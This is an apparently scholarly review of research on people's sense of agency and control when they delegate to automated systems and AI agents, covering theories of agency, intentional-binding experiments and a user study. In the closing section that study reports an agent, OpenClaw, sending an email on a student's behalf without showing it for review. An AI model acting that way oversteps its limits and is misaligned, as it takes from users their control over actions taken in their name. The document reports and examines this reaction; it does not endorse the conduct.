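Synofzik and colleagues propose that the brain combines many cues and gives more weight to the reliable ones. They borrow this idea from research on how people perceive objects. In its standard form, a cue's weight depends on its variance, which measures how noisy it is:

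weight of a cue = (1 ÷ its variance) ÷ (the sum of 1 ÷ variance for all cues).

Suppose there are two cues about an action, on a scale from 0 for "not me" to 1 for "me". The signal from the person's own movement points to 0.9, and the result, which was a little unexpected, points to 0.3. If their variances are 0.01 and 0.04, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined value is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

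If the movement signal becomes much noisier, with a variance of 0.16, the weights swap and the combined value falls to

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Suppose an agent sorts a person's mail alone for twenty minutes. The person gets hardly any signal from their own movements, so they have to judge their control from the result and their beliefs. A good or bad result, or a colleague's remark that "the AI does all that by itself", should therefore change their sense of control more than it would if they had sorted the mail by hand.

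A weighted average can't explain mixed feelings, though, because it produces one value, so a person with conflicting cues should feel moderately in control. Synofzik and colleagues' theory can explain two opposite experiences only because it separates the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. Someone who clicks "approve" forty times may feel agency each time and still conclude, on reflection, that the agent came up with everything. Someone who was away while the agent worked may have the judgement of agency without the feeling.

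This explanation would fail if indirect measures of the feeling of control and people's own ratings always rose and fell together in delegated work, which laboratory experiments can test. Even if the two do separate, the split between feeling and judgement explains less of the testimony than it first seems to. Kannar claimed the design of a program but admitted relying on documentation to understand its details. Both statements were considered judgements about different parts of the work, so they can be explained without a conflict between feeling and judgement.

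### Control at several levels

Pacherie's theory does allow for two judgements. It divides intentions into three levels, each with its own kind of control:

| Level of intention | Example when sorting mail by hand | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Distal | Clear the mailbox before a holiday | Rational: the plan works and still serves its purpose |
| Proximal | Move this newsletter to that folder now | Situational: the immediate action has the expected effect |
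| Motor | The exact movement of the hand | Motor: fast, mostly unconscious corrections |

At each level, people's sense of control depends on how well the result matches what they wanted and expected. Pacherie points out that the match can be good at one level and poor at another. Someone may carry out every step perfectly and still miss the goal because the plan was bad, or reach the goal even though the steps did not go smoothly.

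When a person hands their mailbox to an agent, they keep the distal intention and the agent takes over most of the levels below it. If the mailbox ends up as they wanted, they can feel in control of the plan and out of control of the steps. This is the closest fit to what Kannar and Junee describe. However, the person may also have given up some control at the top level. Pacherie counts watching for side effects as part of rational control, and someone who doesn't know that the agent unsubscribed them from a trade journal can't correct for it.

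Not knowing how something was done can't be the whole reason for feeling out of control, because people rarely know how they do things themselves. Pacherie describes experiments in which people drew a line towards a target without seeing their hand, while a computer shifted the line on the screen to one side. They corrected for small shifts without noticing, and believed their hand had gone where the line went. They began to correct consciously only when the shift exceeded about 14 degrees.

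Pacherie puts more weight on whether people can predict what will happen. Beginners at tennis feel little control even when the ball goes where it should, because they have not yet learned which strokes have which effects. A new user of an agent could likewise get an excellent result and feel little control. If so, the feeling of control should grow as the user learns what the agent tends to do, even if the agent gets no better. This explanation would be wrong if experienced users who could predict the agent's choices felt as little control as beginners.

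Pacherie also separates feeling in control from feeling that one has to exert control, which takes effort, as in lifting a heavy box or reading in a noisy room. A person who corrects an agent every few minutes might call this "being in control" because the corrections work, or "losing control" because so many are necessary. Some apparently mixed reports may come from these two meanings of "control".

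Pacherie was writing about people's own actions. A distal intention leaves many details open, and people have to trust themselves to fill them in later. When people delegate, they have to trust the agent to do so. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* argues that most research has dealt with movements and their outcomes and, in response to generative AI, proposes adding a level for decisions.

Kumar and Srinivasan (2014), in *Naturalizing Sense of Agency with a Hierarchical Event-Control Approach*, propose a different relation between the levels, in which control over a goal overrides control over finer movements. They tested this with a game in which 16 volunteers each used a joystick to steer one of eight "wolves" on a screen and tried to catch a "sheep" before the other wolves did. A computer steered the other seven wolves and also helped to steer the volunteer's. In the trials the researchers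 analysed, the joystick had between a quarter and all of the control over the volunteer's wolf.

After each trial, volunteers said which wolf was theirs, how strongly they identified with it and how much their actions had affected its movement. They identified more strongly with their wolf when the joystick had more control and the wolf lost, but the joystick's share of control made no detectable difference when the wolf won.

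The results for felt control were less consistent. In the first experiment, volunteers said their actions had more effect when the joystick had more control, and winning did not detectably change this pattern. In a second experiment, with 22 volunteers and one rival chasing the sheep, winning canceled the effect of joystick control on both ratings. Kumar and Srinivasan had predicted that fewer rivals might have this result, but for felt control, the rating that matters most here, they found it in only one of the two experiments.

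Their "goal-level control" also differs somewhat from the control that a person keeps when delegating, because the experimenters chose the goal and counted volunteers as having control over it when their wolf caught the sheep. The experiments therefore concern success, and they suggest that people who get a good result care less about how much of the steering they did. In the mailbox case, someone who comes back to a well-sorted inbox might feel almost as much in control as if they had sorted it by hand.

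A good result sometimes makes up for a lack of control over the steps, but not always. *The right face at the wrong place* reports that participants rejected outcomes they wanted if an unintended action had produced them. It also describes a study in which Logan and Crump secretly corrected some of skilled typists' errors on the screen and inserted others. The typists took credit for the corrections and accepted blame for the inserted errors.

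### Responsibility without practice or information

Engineers began studying a related problem long before AI agents existed. In supervisory control, a person instructs and monitors an automated system instead of doing the task by hand. Researchers have found that people in this role have trouble noticing errors, understanding what the system is doing and deciding what to do next. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) review this "out-of-the-loop" problem in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* and suggest that a weaker sense of agency may contribute to it.

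In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explains how the problem arises in industrial plants. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator to step in when something goes wrong. But the operator's skills fade without practice, and the cases that need a person tend to be unusual and demand more skill than normal. The operator also lacks current knowledge of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.

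Watching the system more closely doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She also calls it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can. The person can't check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

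*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor AI agents in office work. In the mailbox case, a client might call about a missing contract after the agent has sorted everything for six months. When the person sorted mail by hand, they knew that this client used two addresses and put important requests in the last line. They no longer know such things or which folder to look in, but they must still answer the client. They could have checked the agent's work every day, but they had handed over the mailbox because they had no time to read three hundred messages.

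The person still has authority over the mailbox but has lost much of the ability to use it. This is mainly a loss of actual control, and the person may not feel it for a while. Bainbridge notes that automatic systems can compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control. A person with an empty inbox may similarly feel in command until the client calls. Others may be uneasy much earlier. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

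The argument is weaker when stopping does little harm. An aircraft in the air has to be kept stable while someone works out what is wrong, but most email can wait until tomorrow. Bainbridge accepts that a process can shut down if doing so is easy and costs little. An agent can also answer questions about its work, which a 1983 control panel could not. If Bainbridge's reasoning applies to agents, people who have delegated for months should be worse at taking over than people who still do the work by hand, and the difference should be larger when the agent rarely fails. If a one-page summary from the agent removed this difference, the problem would be much less serious than it was in industrial plants.

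### More control now and less later

Consumer researchers have described mixed feelings about technology as something people live with rather than a mistake to correct. In a 1998 study of how people lived with household technology, David Glen Mick and Susan Fournier identified eight paradoxes. One was control and chaos, meaning that a device can bring order to someone's life and also disrupt it. Similarly, an agent that clears the inbox also creates folders, rules and mistakes that someone has to manage. The paradox describes the experience well but does little to predict who will have it. To test it, researchers would have to show that the order and the disorder come from the same features, so that removing one reduces the other.

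Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013), in *The Autonomy Paradox*, offer a more specific mechanism. They found that mobile email devices gave professionals flexibility, peace of mind and control over their interactions in the short term. But because everyone could answer from anywhere, colleagues and clients came to expect it. The professionals became more involved in their work and less able to disconnect from it. They saw their choice to work anywhere and at any time as evidence of their autonomy, but ended up working everywhere and all the time.

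These professionals valued their personal autonomy, but this competed with their commitment to colleagues and clients. According to a passage from *The Autonomy Paradox* quoted in a 2013 blog post, they did not feel "frustrated or trapped". So this is only partly a case of feeling both in control and out of control. Much of what they lost was actual autonomy, and the researchers could see that loss more clearly than some of the professionals could.

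The same could happen with the mailbox agent. If it answers clients within a minute, clients will start to expect an answer within a minute. If their agents also write more messages because writing has become easy, the person may be unable to switch off their own agent without falling behind. Each decision to use the agent was free and sensible, but together they have made it hard to stop. This mechanism needs other people, so it should be weak for someone whose agent sorts family photographs. If the pressure to keep an agent running were just as strong for private tasks, something else would have to explain it. (Clark's guilt about idle research agents may be an example.)

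The autonomy paradox is about control over working life more than control over a particular task. A person could feel that they direct every reply and still feel unable to stop replying. If an interviewer only asked "do you feel in control when you use your agent?", the answer might be about either kind of control.

### The illusion of control

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" for cases where people expect to influence an outcome that depends on chance. In one experiment, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted much more money to give it up than people who had been handed one, although choosing did not improve the odds. Langer argued that choice, familiarity and active involvement are normally signs that skill matters, and people respond to these signs even when it doesn't. Wegner and Wheatley cite a study by Langer and Roth in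 which people who made many correct predictions early were likely to think they controlled a chance event.

Using an agent involves many of these signs. The person with the mailbox chooses the words of the instruction, adjusts settings and may add "be careful with clients". If the first few batches of mail come out well, they may credit their careful wording, when the agent would have done the same without it. On this theory, the feeling of being in control is partly mistaken, and the feeling of being out of control may be more accurate.

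Researchers could test this by giving some users a setting that does nothing, such as a slider labelled "caution". If it increased felt control as much as a working slider did, even after long use, the illusion would be large. If users soon noticed that it made no difference, their sense of control would reflect the slider's actual effect. Pagliari and colleagues say that illusions of control are common when people use automated systems and may help by keeping operators engaged, but that creating them on purpose raises ethical questions.

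The main reply is that choosing a goal is real control. Unlike picking a different lottery ticket, which leaves the chance of winning the same, giving the agent a different instruction would have changed what happened to the mailbox. If the person had asked it to answer the three clients and leave everything else alone, the newsletters would still be in the inbox. Junee gives essentially this answer to the worry about handing away agency, and it is right about the choice of goal.

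But that answer doesn't cover everything people feel in control of. The person's goal affected whether the mailbox was sorted, but the tone of their instruction may have had no effect. They can reject a bad folder, but only if they open it. They may also believe they could stop the agent before it sends a reply, when sending one takes only a second. The same person can therefore have real control over the goal and an illusion of control over the details or stopping the agent.

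### Where the theories conflict

The theories conflict most clearly over what happens when the agent succeeds. If Kumar and Srinivasan are right that success at the higher level cancels the effect of lower-level control, people should feel both in control and out of control mainly when the result is bad. On Pacherie's theory, they can feel both even when they get the result they wanted. Junee's doubts arose while nearly all of the agents were finishing their work, which favours Pacherie, but one person's testimony isn't enough to decide between the theories. An experiment could provide stronger evidence by giving people the same good result from an agent whose steps were either predictable or surprising, then asking separately how much control they felt over the goal and over the steps.

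Other theories differ on what would happen if people were shown the agent's plan. Under the strict comparator model, seeing the plan should not change the feeling of agency, because the person still doesn't move. Wegner and Wheatley would expect the feeling to increase if the plan appeared just before the agent acted. Under Langer's theory, that increase would be an illusion if the person had no power to change the plan. Bainbridge would focus on whether the person could now take over, and seeing the plan for three seconds would help little with that.

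Several of the theories could be true together because they concern different things. The comparator model may explain the click, Wegner's conditions may explain why the agent's part in the work weakens the person's sense of having caused it, and Pacherie's levels may explain why the person can give two honest answers. Mazmanian and colleagues' mechanism could also apply among everyone who exchanges mail with that person.

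Pacherie's and Bainbridge's theories are also compatible, though they seem to conflict over long use. People should feel more in control of an agent as they learn to predict it, but become less able to correct it or do without it as they stop doing the work themselves. Someone who has used a mailbox agent for two years could therefore feel more in control than on the first day while actually having less control.

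## Laboratory experiments on automation and giving orders

If the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency can differ when people delegate, intentional binding and ratings of control should sometimes give different results. Psychologists have used one or both measures while people supervised an autopilot, gave orders to other people or instructed a computer. The tasks were far smaller than those people give AI agents, and most of the delays participants timed lasted less than a second, but the experimenters knew exactly which decisions each participant had made.

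### Handing decisions to an autopilot

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people at a French aerospace laboratory supervise a simulated aircraft. None had particular expertise in flying. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the route, someone had to choose a new heading, dial it in with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. A message showing whether the manoeuvre had worked appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the press, and participants estimated the delay.

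The computer always detected the conflict. What it did after that depended on the level of automation:

| Level of automation | Chose the heading | Dialled it in | Pressed the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and dialling | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

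With each step the computer took over, participants judged the delay to be longer, so binding weakened. Their ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3, also fell at each step, so the feeling and the judgement agreed in this experiment.

Participants pressed the same button at every level except full automation, and the same message followed after the same delays. Only the work before the press differed, yet it affected how they experienced the interval after it. Someone who approves an agent's plan at a permission prompt is in much the same position as a participant who only pressed the button. If the result carries over, people should feel less agency when they click "approve" on an action the agent chose than on one they chose themselves.

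The experiment was small, with nine trials and one rating per person at each level. Binding did not change detectably at the 750 ms delay, which is odd because researchers usually find binding at short intervals. Berberian and colleagues report an average correlation of −0.84 between the two measures, but they calculated it for each person from only four points. Any two measures that both change steadily with automation will correlate strongly when calculated this way. The correlation does not show that people with unusually strong binding also felt unusually in control.

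### Help that increases the sense of control

Automation can also make people feel more in control. In Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. The computer reduced their errors by a set percentage. If a participant's movement would have left the cursor 100 pixels off centre, it appeared 67 pixels off under 33% automation and 10 pixels off under 90% automation. Under full automation, the cursor stayed on the centre whatever the participant did.

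Each of the two experiments had 30 participants. The researchers did not tell them about the automation. After every trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had done.

In the first experiment, participants felt more in control with 33% automation than with none. Their ratings at 66% did not differ detectably from those at 33% or with no automation. Under full automation, they felt less in control than with no automation, although they thought they had performed better. The second experiment tested where this drop in the feeling of control began. Ratings of control at 80%, 85% and 90% automation were about the same as with no automation, and at 95% they were lower.

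Ratings of the sense of agency rose most clearly at 33% automation, seem to have been slipping before 80%, and fell below the level for unaided control above 90%. Ueda and colleagues summarise this as a sense of agency that rises with automation and begins to decline above 90%, but the decline seems to have begun earlier. The 90% refers to a reduction in error, not a share of the work, so it does not mean that an AI agent could do 90% of a project before its user felt a loss of control.

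Ueda and colleagues favor the explanation that people compare how well they expected to do with the result they see. People can therefore mistake a modest improvement for their own skill, but not when the help is so strong that the cursor never misses. However, Ueda and colleagues also cite an experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which people felt more in control with assistance even though they knew about it.

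The autopilot and joystick results can both be true because the computer took over different things in each experiment. Berberian and colleagues took decisions and actions away from participants one by one. Ueda and colleagues let participants steer the whole time, towards a goal they understood, and made their steering more successful. A person may therefore feel less in control when an agent decides which emails deserve an answer, and more in control when it tidies the answer they are typing.

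The two studies also measured different things. Ueda and colleagues collected only ratings, so their study cannot show whether binding would also have risen with the help.

### Giving orders to another person

Delegation to people is a useful comparison because the person who carries out an order has a will of their own. In *Action and perception in social contexts* (2014), Pfister, Obhi and colleagues tested pairs of a leader and a follower. The leader pressed a key whenever they liked. A tone sounded 100 to 600 ms later, and the follower then pressed a second key as fast as possible. In the second of two experiments, the follower's press produced another tone.

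Both people estimated the intervals, and the researchers looked for binding by comparing the leaders' estimates with the followers'. In both experiments, leaders gave shorter estimates than followers for the interval between the leader's press and the first tone, and for the interval between that tone and the follower's press. Leaders thus seemed to experience the follower's action partly as an effect of their own. Leaders' and followers' estimates did not differ for the interval between the follower's press and the final tone.

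Leaders seem to feel agency over the other person's action but not over its result. The evidence that their agency doesn't extend to the result is weak, however. The second experiment analysed 23 people, and its test of whether the leader's advantage differed between intervals was not statistically significant (p = 0.094, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The comparison between leaders and followers is also ambiguous, because equal estimates for the final tone could mean that neither person felt agency over it or that both felt the same amount.

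Leaders in that study decided only when to press a key, and little depended on it. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) gave people a decision with consequences. They tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as the commander, the person at the keyboard and the "victim". One key gave the victim a mildly painful electric shock and earned €0.05. The other key did neither. Both keys produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 ms.

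In one condition, the person at the keyboard chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided and gave a spoken order. The tone followed the keypress after an average of 500 ms. Both people estimated this delay and afterwards rated how responsible they had felt. The researchers excluded one participant whose estimates did not follow the real delays.

| What the participant did | Average estimate of the delay | Responsibility rating |
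|---|---|---|
| Chose and pressed the key | 437 ms | 89% |
| Pressed the key under orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Ordered someone else to press | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Watched someone else choose and press | 475 ms | Not reported |

Commanders showed weaker binding than people who carried out their own choice. Giving the order produced no more binding than watching someone else decide. Yet commanders rated themselves almost as responsible as people who had pressed the key by choice, and the difference was not significant.

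Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders reported feeling responsible because they knew they ought to. But their answers could also have been accurate. The experiment asked about responsibility rather than control, and a person can accept responsibility for a shock they ordered without any immediate feeling of having delivered it.

The commanders had also timed someone else's keypress, which alone could explain the weak binding. A second experiment, with 31 women in the analysis, tried to remove this problem. Commanders gave their orders by pressing a key and estimated the time from their own press to the tone. The person at the keyboard had to obey the order, was free to disobey it, or received an instruction that the computer had chosen at random.

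Commanders' responsibility ratings followed their real influence closely. They averaged 90% when the other person had to obey, 64% when the instruction was random and 42% when the other person could refuse. Binding did not differ detectably between the three conditions.

Caspar and colleagues take this as further evidence that people feel little agency when someone else carries out their decision. However, commanders never delivered the shock themselves over the same interval, so the experiment lacks the comparison needed to show a loss of agency. The intervals were also longer and more variable than usual because they included the other person's reaction time. There is firmer evidence that commanders clearly recognised how much influence they had, but that their binding did not reflect it.

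Giving orders also had no consistent effect on how many shocks people chose to give. In the first experiment, they ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they delivered personally (31.6 out of 60, compared with 29.2). In the second, they ordered fewer (31.3, compared with 36.3).

### Giving instructions to a computer

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) is the laboratory work closest to delegating to software. It reports two online studies in which a computer replaced the human follower. Neither study used an AI agent, and although the paper is from October 2026, the first study took place under COVID-19 restrictions.

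The first study closely followed the design of Pfister and colleagues. A keypress caused a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction and a square on the screen moved that way. The 35 people in the analysis showed binding between their keypress and the beep but none between the voice and the movement. However, it made no difference to them where the square went, and the beep separated their instruction from the computer's response. Didion and colleagues corrected both problems in a second study, analysing data from 47 of the 50 people they recruited.

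Participants now played a simple game in which a ghost-like character won or lost 10 points. Each round went as follows:

1. The participant pressed a key.
2. After 300 to 700 ms, the computer's voice said "left" or "right".
3. After another 200 to 600 ms, the character moved in that direction and won or lost points.
4. The participant estimated one of the two intervals.

In the specific condition, participants pressed the left or right arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random. After every 18 rounds, they also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the character's movement in the latest round.

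Participants showed binding for the computer's response. After a correction for the length of the interval, they underestimated the time from their keypress to the voice by about 42 ms. They overestimated the time from the voice to the movement by about 31 ms, but this error was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.059). Choosing the direction made no detectable difference to either error.

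Participants mostly said that they had caused the movement when they had picked its direction. When they had pressed the space bar for a random direction, they mostly said that they had not caused it, even if that direction won them points. A good result alone therefore did not make them feel that they had caused the movement.

Someone could therefore press "left", hear "left", see the character go left and say that they had caused it, yet show no sign of binding between the word and the movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people judge themselves the cause of such outcomes without an immediate feeling of agency over them. Synofzik and colleagues' theory allows for this separation between judgement and feeling.

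The half of this conclusion that rests on the ratings is better supported than the half that rests on the binding results. The interval for the outcome began with the computer's voice instead of the participant's keypress, so it was not the kind of interval researchers normally use to measure binding. Nobody estimated the whole time from the keypress to the movement, which ran from 500 to 1,300 ms. If participants felt that their keypress and the movement belonged together, the study would have missed it.

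The two intervals also involved different events, since one ran from a keypress to a spoken word and the other from a spoken word to a movement on a screen. People might misjudge the two intervals differently even if they had no part in either. The researchers could not test this because they had no rounds that the computer started by itself.

People tend to underestimate long intervals more than short ones, so Didion and colleagues used a regression to predict each error from the length of the interval and then analysed the residuals. This correction causes a further difficulty, because the residuals in an ordinary regression average zero over all the data. A negative figure for one interval therefore tends to come with a positive figure for the other.

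Suppose both intervals are 500 ms long. One group judges the first to be 450 ms and the second 520 ms, so their errors are −50 and +20. The average error is −15, and the leftovers are

−50 − (−15) = −35 and 20 − (−15) = +35.

Another group judges the intervals to be 400 ms and 470 ms. Their errors are −100 and −30, and subtracting the average of −65 again leaves −35 and +35. The second group experienced both intervals as shorter than they were, but the leftovers cannot show this because they only show which interval seemed shorter than the other.

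The second study therefore establishes only a difference in binding of a little over 70 ms between the two intervals. Didion and colleagues say that the uncorrected errors in their first study gave a similar pattern, which is somewhat reassuring. But the corrected figures don't support the stronger claim that there was "no binding for the outcome".

The ratings are easier to interpret, but they apply less to AI agents than the word "instruction" suggests, because the computer followed a fixed script. In the specific condition, it repeated the participant's choice and carried it out without deciding anything, so it is unsurprising that people thought they had caused the result. An AI agent told to "answer these three clients" has to decide what to say to them.

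The general condition is also a poor model of a vague instruction. Someone who tells an agent to "sort out my inbox" has chosen a goal and left the details open, whereas participants who pressed the space bar had chosen only when the next random move would happen. People in the specific condition had a choice, could predict the movement and nearly always got what they wanted. Any of these differences could have raised their ratings.

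The study also can't show whether people would admit responsibility for an instruction that went badly, because participants chose the direction that won points in 99% of specific rounds and the researchers dropped the few rounds with the other choice. Didion and colleagues say that, without further evidence, they cannot prove the results apply to personal agents or to tasks with greater consequences.

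### Whether binding measures agency at all

Pfister, Caspar and Didion and their colleagues all treat binding as a sign of agency. This assumption goes back to an experiment in which Patrick Haggard and others found binding between a voluntary keypress and a tone. When a magnetic pulse over the brain made the finger twitch, the interval between the twitch and the tone seemed longer instead. Binding therefore appeared to depend on intending the movement.

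Critics think intentional binding depends on cause and effect. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by one of the researchers involved, explains that people perceive two events as closer together in space and time when they take them to have a common cause. Pressing a key is one way to produce such a pair of events, but there may be nothing special about the intention to press it.

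In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Psychological Science), Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and others tested intentional binding in virtual reality. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand press it while they did nothing, or saw the button move by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button, and weaker when the button moved by itself. But participants reported more agency when they had pressed the button themselves, so binding did not follow the sense of agency it was supposed to measure.

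In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) replied that the test might have hidden a real difference. When people are unsure how long an interval lasted, they tend to guess close to the average of recent intervals. Suzuki and the others had mixed short and long intervals at random, which encourages such guesses. Wiesing and Zimmermann therefore tested 26 people with intervals of the same length grouped together. The average estimate was 271 ms after a participant's own press, 308 ms when the button moved alone and 335 ms when a virtual hand pressed it.

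They then went back to a random order with another 26 people. If random order had caused the earlier result, the difference should have shrunk. People's own button presses still produced stronger binding, and a direct repeat of the original procedure also failed to reproduce its result. This is good evidence against the claim that watching a virtual hand is as effective as pressing the button. The original result remains unexplained, because returning to a random order did not reproduce it.

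It also leaves another objection unanswered. In Wiesing and Zimmermann's comparison, participants moved when they pressed the button and kept still when they watched. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, point out that movement by itself can change how people perceive time. In their task, people pressed a key voluntarily in both conditions. In one, the press made a symbol on the screen change colour. In the other, the symbol had been changing colour all along, so its last change after the press seemed bound to happen anyway.

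Participants felt responsible for the colour change in the first condition but not in the second, yet binding did not differ between the two. In an earlier experiment, the same group found the usual effect when they compared a keypress with merely watching, so their method could detect binding. Gutzeit and colleagues conclude that the link between binding and agency may come from comparing conditions that differ in more than agency.

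Defenders of binding can reply that participants may have had the same immediate feeling of agency in both conditions, since they pressed a key of their own accord each time and saw a colour change soon afterwards. Perhaps only their considered judgement told them that the symbol would have changed anyway. On that view, Gutzeit and colleagues found the separation of feeling and judgement that the theory predicts. But this makes the measure hard to test, because binding can be said to measure agency when it agrees with ratings and a different part of agency when it doesn't. To avoid this problem, researchers need some independent sign of the feeling.

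The original evidence from involuntary movements also has problems. People can't predict when a magnetic pulse will make their finger twitch, and predictability affects the perception of time. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a study by Kirsch and others that controlled for predictability and found no difference in binding between voluntary and involuntary movements. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* proposes that people shift their judgment of the interval towards the gap they expect between a cause and its effect, whether or not they meant to act. In this model, an involuntary twitch can make the interval seem longer because people perceive the twitch late.

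*The developmental profile of temporal binding* reports an experiment in which children and adults judged the delay between two events to be shorter when one caused the other, even if the experimenter had started the sequence. This effect, called temporal binding, was somewhat stronger when the participants had started the sequence themselves. The results fit an intermediate position, in which causation produces most of the binding and one's own action adds a little. They can't settle whether the addition comes from the intention or from the movement.

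### A computer that pulls the hand

*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, March 2026) relates the dispute to working with machines. (Suzuki also led the virtual-reality study.) In the experiment, 46 students used a motorised arm to guide a cursor to one of two virtual buttons. Each student did the task under three conditions: alone, with a computer, and with another student. When they worked with a partner, the cursor stayed halfway between the two partners' positions, and the arm pulled each student's hand towards it. The computer picked a button at random and never switched.

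A tone sounded 300, 500 or 700 ms after the button press. At the end, students rated how strongly they had felt they were intentionally pressing the button, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.57 when they worked alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer.

Students' average estimates of the interval hardly differed, at about 495 ms alone, 518 ms with another student and 488 ms with the computer. These figures exclude five students whose estimates did not reliably follow the real delays. Nearly everyone said that the computer had taken away their sense of acting intentionally, but there was no sign of this loss in the binding measure.

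Binding was still related to agency, however. Among students working with another student, those who felt they were pressing the button intentionally showed stronger binding than those who did not. They also tended to lead the movement. Woolford and Suzuki think that binding reflects how well a person can predict the movement and its effect. The computer's pull was rigid but predictable, which would explain why it left binding intact.

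If they are right, binding may be least useful in the cases where people most want to use it, because an agent that does the same thing every time could produce strong binding in a user who has no influence over it.

### If the critics are right

If a causal account is correct, several results would still stand but would mean something different. The commanders in Caspar and colleagues' study may have seen a weaker causal link when someone else pressed the key. The participants in Didion and colleagues' study may have connected their keypress with the voice more closely than they connected the voice with the movement. Neither finding would then show what people felt about their own control.

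The autopilot experiment is harder to reinterpret in this way, because the same button press caused the same message at three levels of automation. But differences in attention could also explain the result. Gutzeit and colleagues discuss a model of time perception in which people doing a demanding task pay less attention to time and so judge intervals to be shorter. Choosing a heading, dialling it in and pressing a button takes more attention than just pressing the button. Estimates could have grown longer with automation because participants had less to do.

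The findings from participants' ratings would hold whatever intentional binding measures. Berberian and colleagues' participants said they had less part in the manoeuvre as the autopilot took over, and Ueda and colleagues' participants felt more in control with a little help. People who instructed a computer still distinguished between a direction they had chosen and a random one.

There would then be less support for the idea that people who delegate have a weak immediate feeling of agency but a strong judgement of it. Researchers would need another way to measure the feeling, and the best-known alternative is no better suited to delegation. It relies on people perceiving a touch or sound as weaker when they produce it themselves, which is why they can't tickle themselves. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, this measure is unsuitable when the effect may come more than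 200 ms after the action.

Pacherie's explanation of mixed feelings does not depend on this dispute, because it is based on separate judgements about the goal and the steps. Didion and colleagues asked participants only about the final movement, not about how much they controlled the computer's response, and the computer had no steps of its own to choose.

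## Experiments with people using AI agents

The computers in the laboratory experiments had almost nothing to decide, whereas AI agents choose steps that a person may not have foreseen. Several teams have now run experiments in which people gave such agents realistic tasks. Most of these teams studied trust, mental effort or understanding rather than the sense of agency, and none measured intentional binding. Only one asked people how much control they had felt, and it asked about software much simpler than an AI agent.

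### An email sent without asking

For *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can browse the web, read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The researchers gave the agent made-up documents and a test email account.

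After each task, the students answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average answers to five of them:

| Task | Success | Trust | Knew beforehand what it would do | Needed supervision | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 2.05 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 4.65 |
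| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 2.35 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw wrote the email and sent it without showing it to the student first. Students wanted the agent to ask first far more for this task than for any other, and they trusted it less on this task than on three of the other four tasks. In their written comments, all 20 students mentioned that it had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview.

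The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret". The person accepts that the agent did the job well but objects to it taking an action they had not authorised. Delegation regret differs from disappointment with a bad result and from confusion about what an automated system has done. One student thought it might be risky to let OpenClaw send an email unchecked, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided".

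"Not authorised" is only partly accurate, because the task was to have the agent draft and send the email. Another student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it, but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". This student had authorised sending an email but not that particular message. By sending it immediately, the agent took away part of the student's goal-level control.

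The students wanted to make one decision at the right moment, which takes much less effort than following every step. They did not seem to want to watch the agent more closely, and their ratings of how much supervision it needed did not differ detectably between tasks.

Some students also objected to harmless surprises. Eight of the 20 were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file while planning their two days, and one complained that it "failed to mention" this. Yet students felt little need for the agent to ask first in this task, so perhaps telling them about the file would have satisfied them.

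The evidence for delegation regret is weaker than the unanimous comments make it seem. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the distrust may have been about its quality. The researchers report that most students rated the email as adequate or good, but did not ask them to rate their regret. They also asked students to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited complaints. This version of OpenClaw did not show emails for approval, so the students were partly reacting to one design choice.

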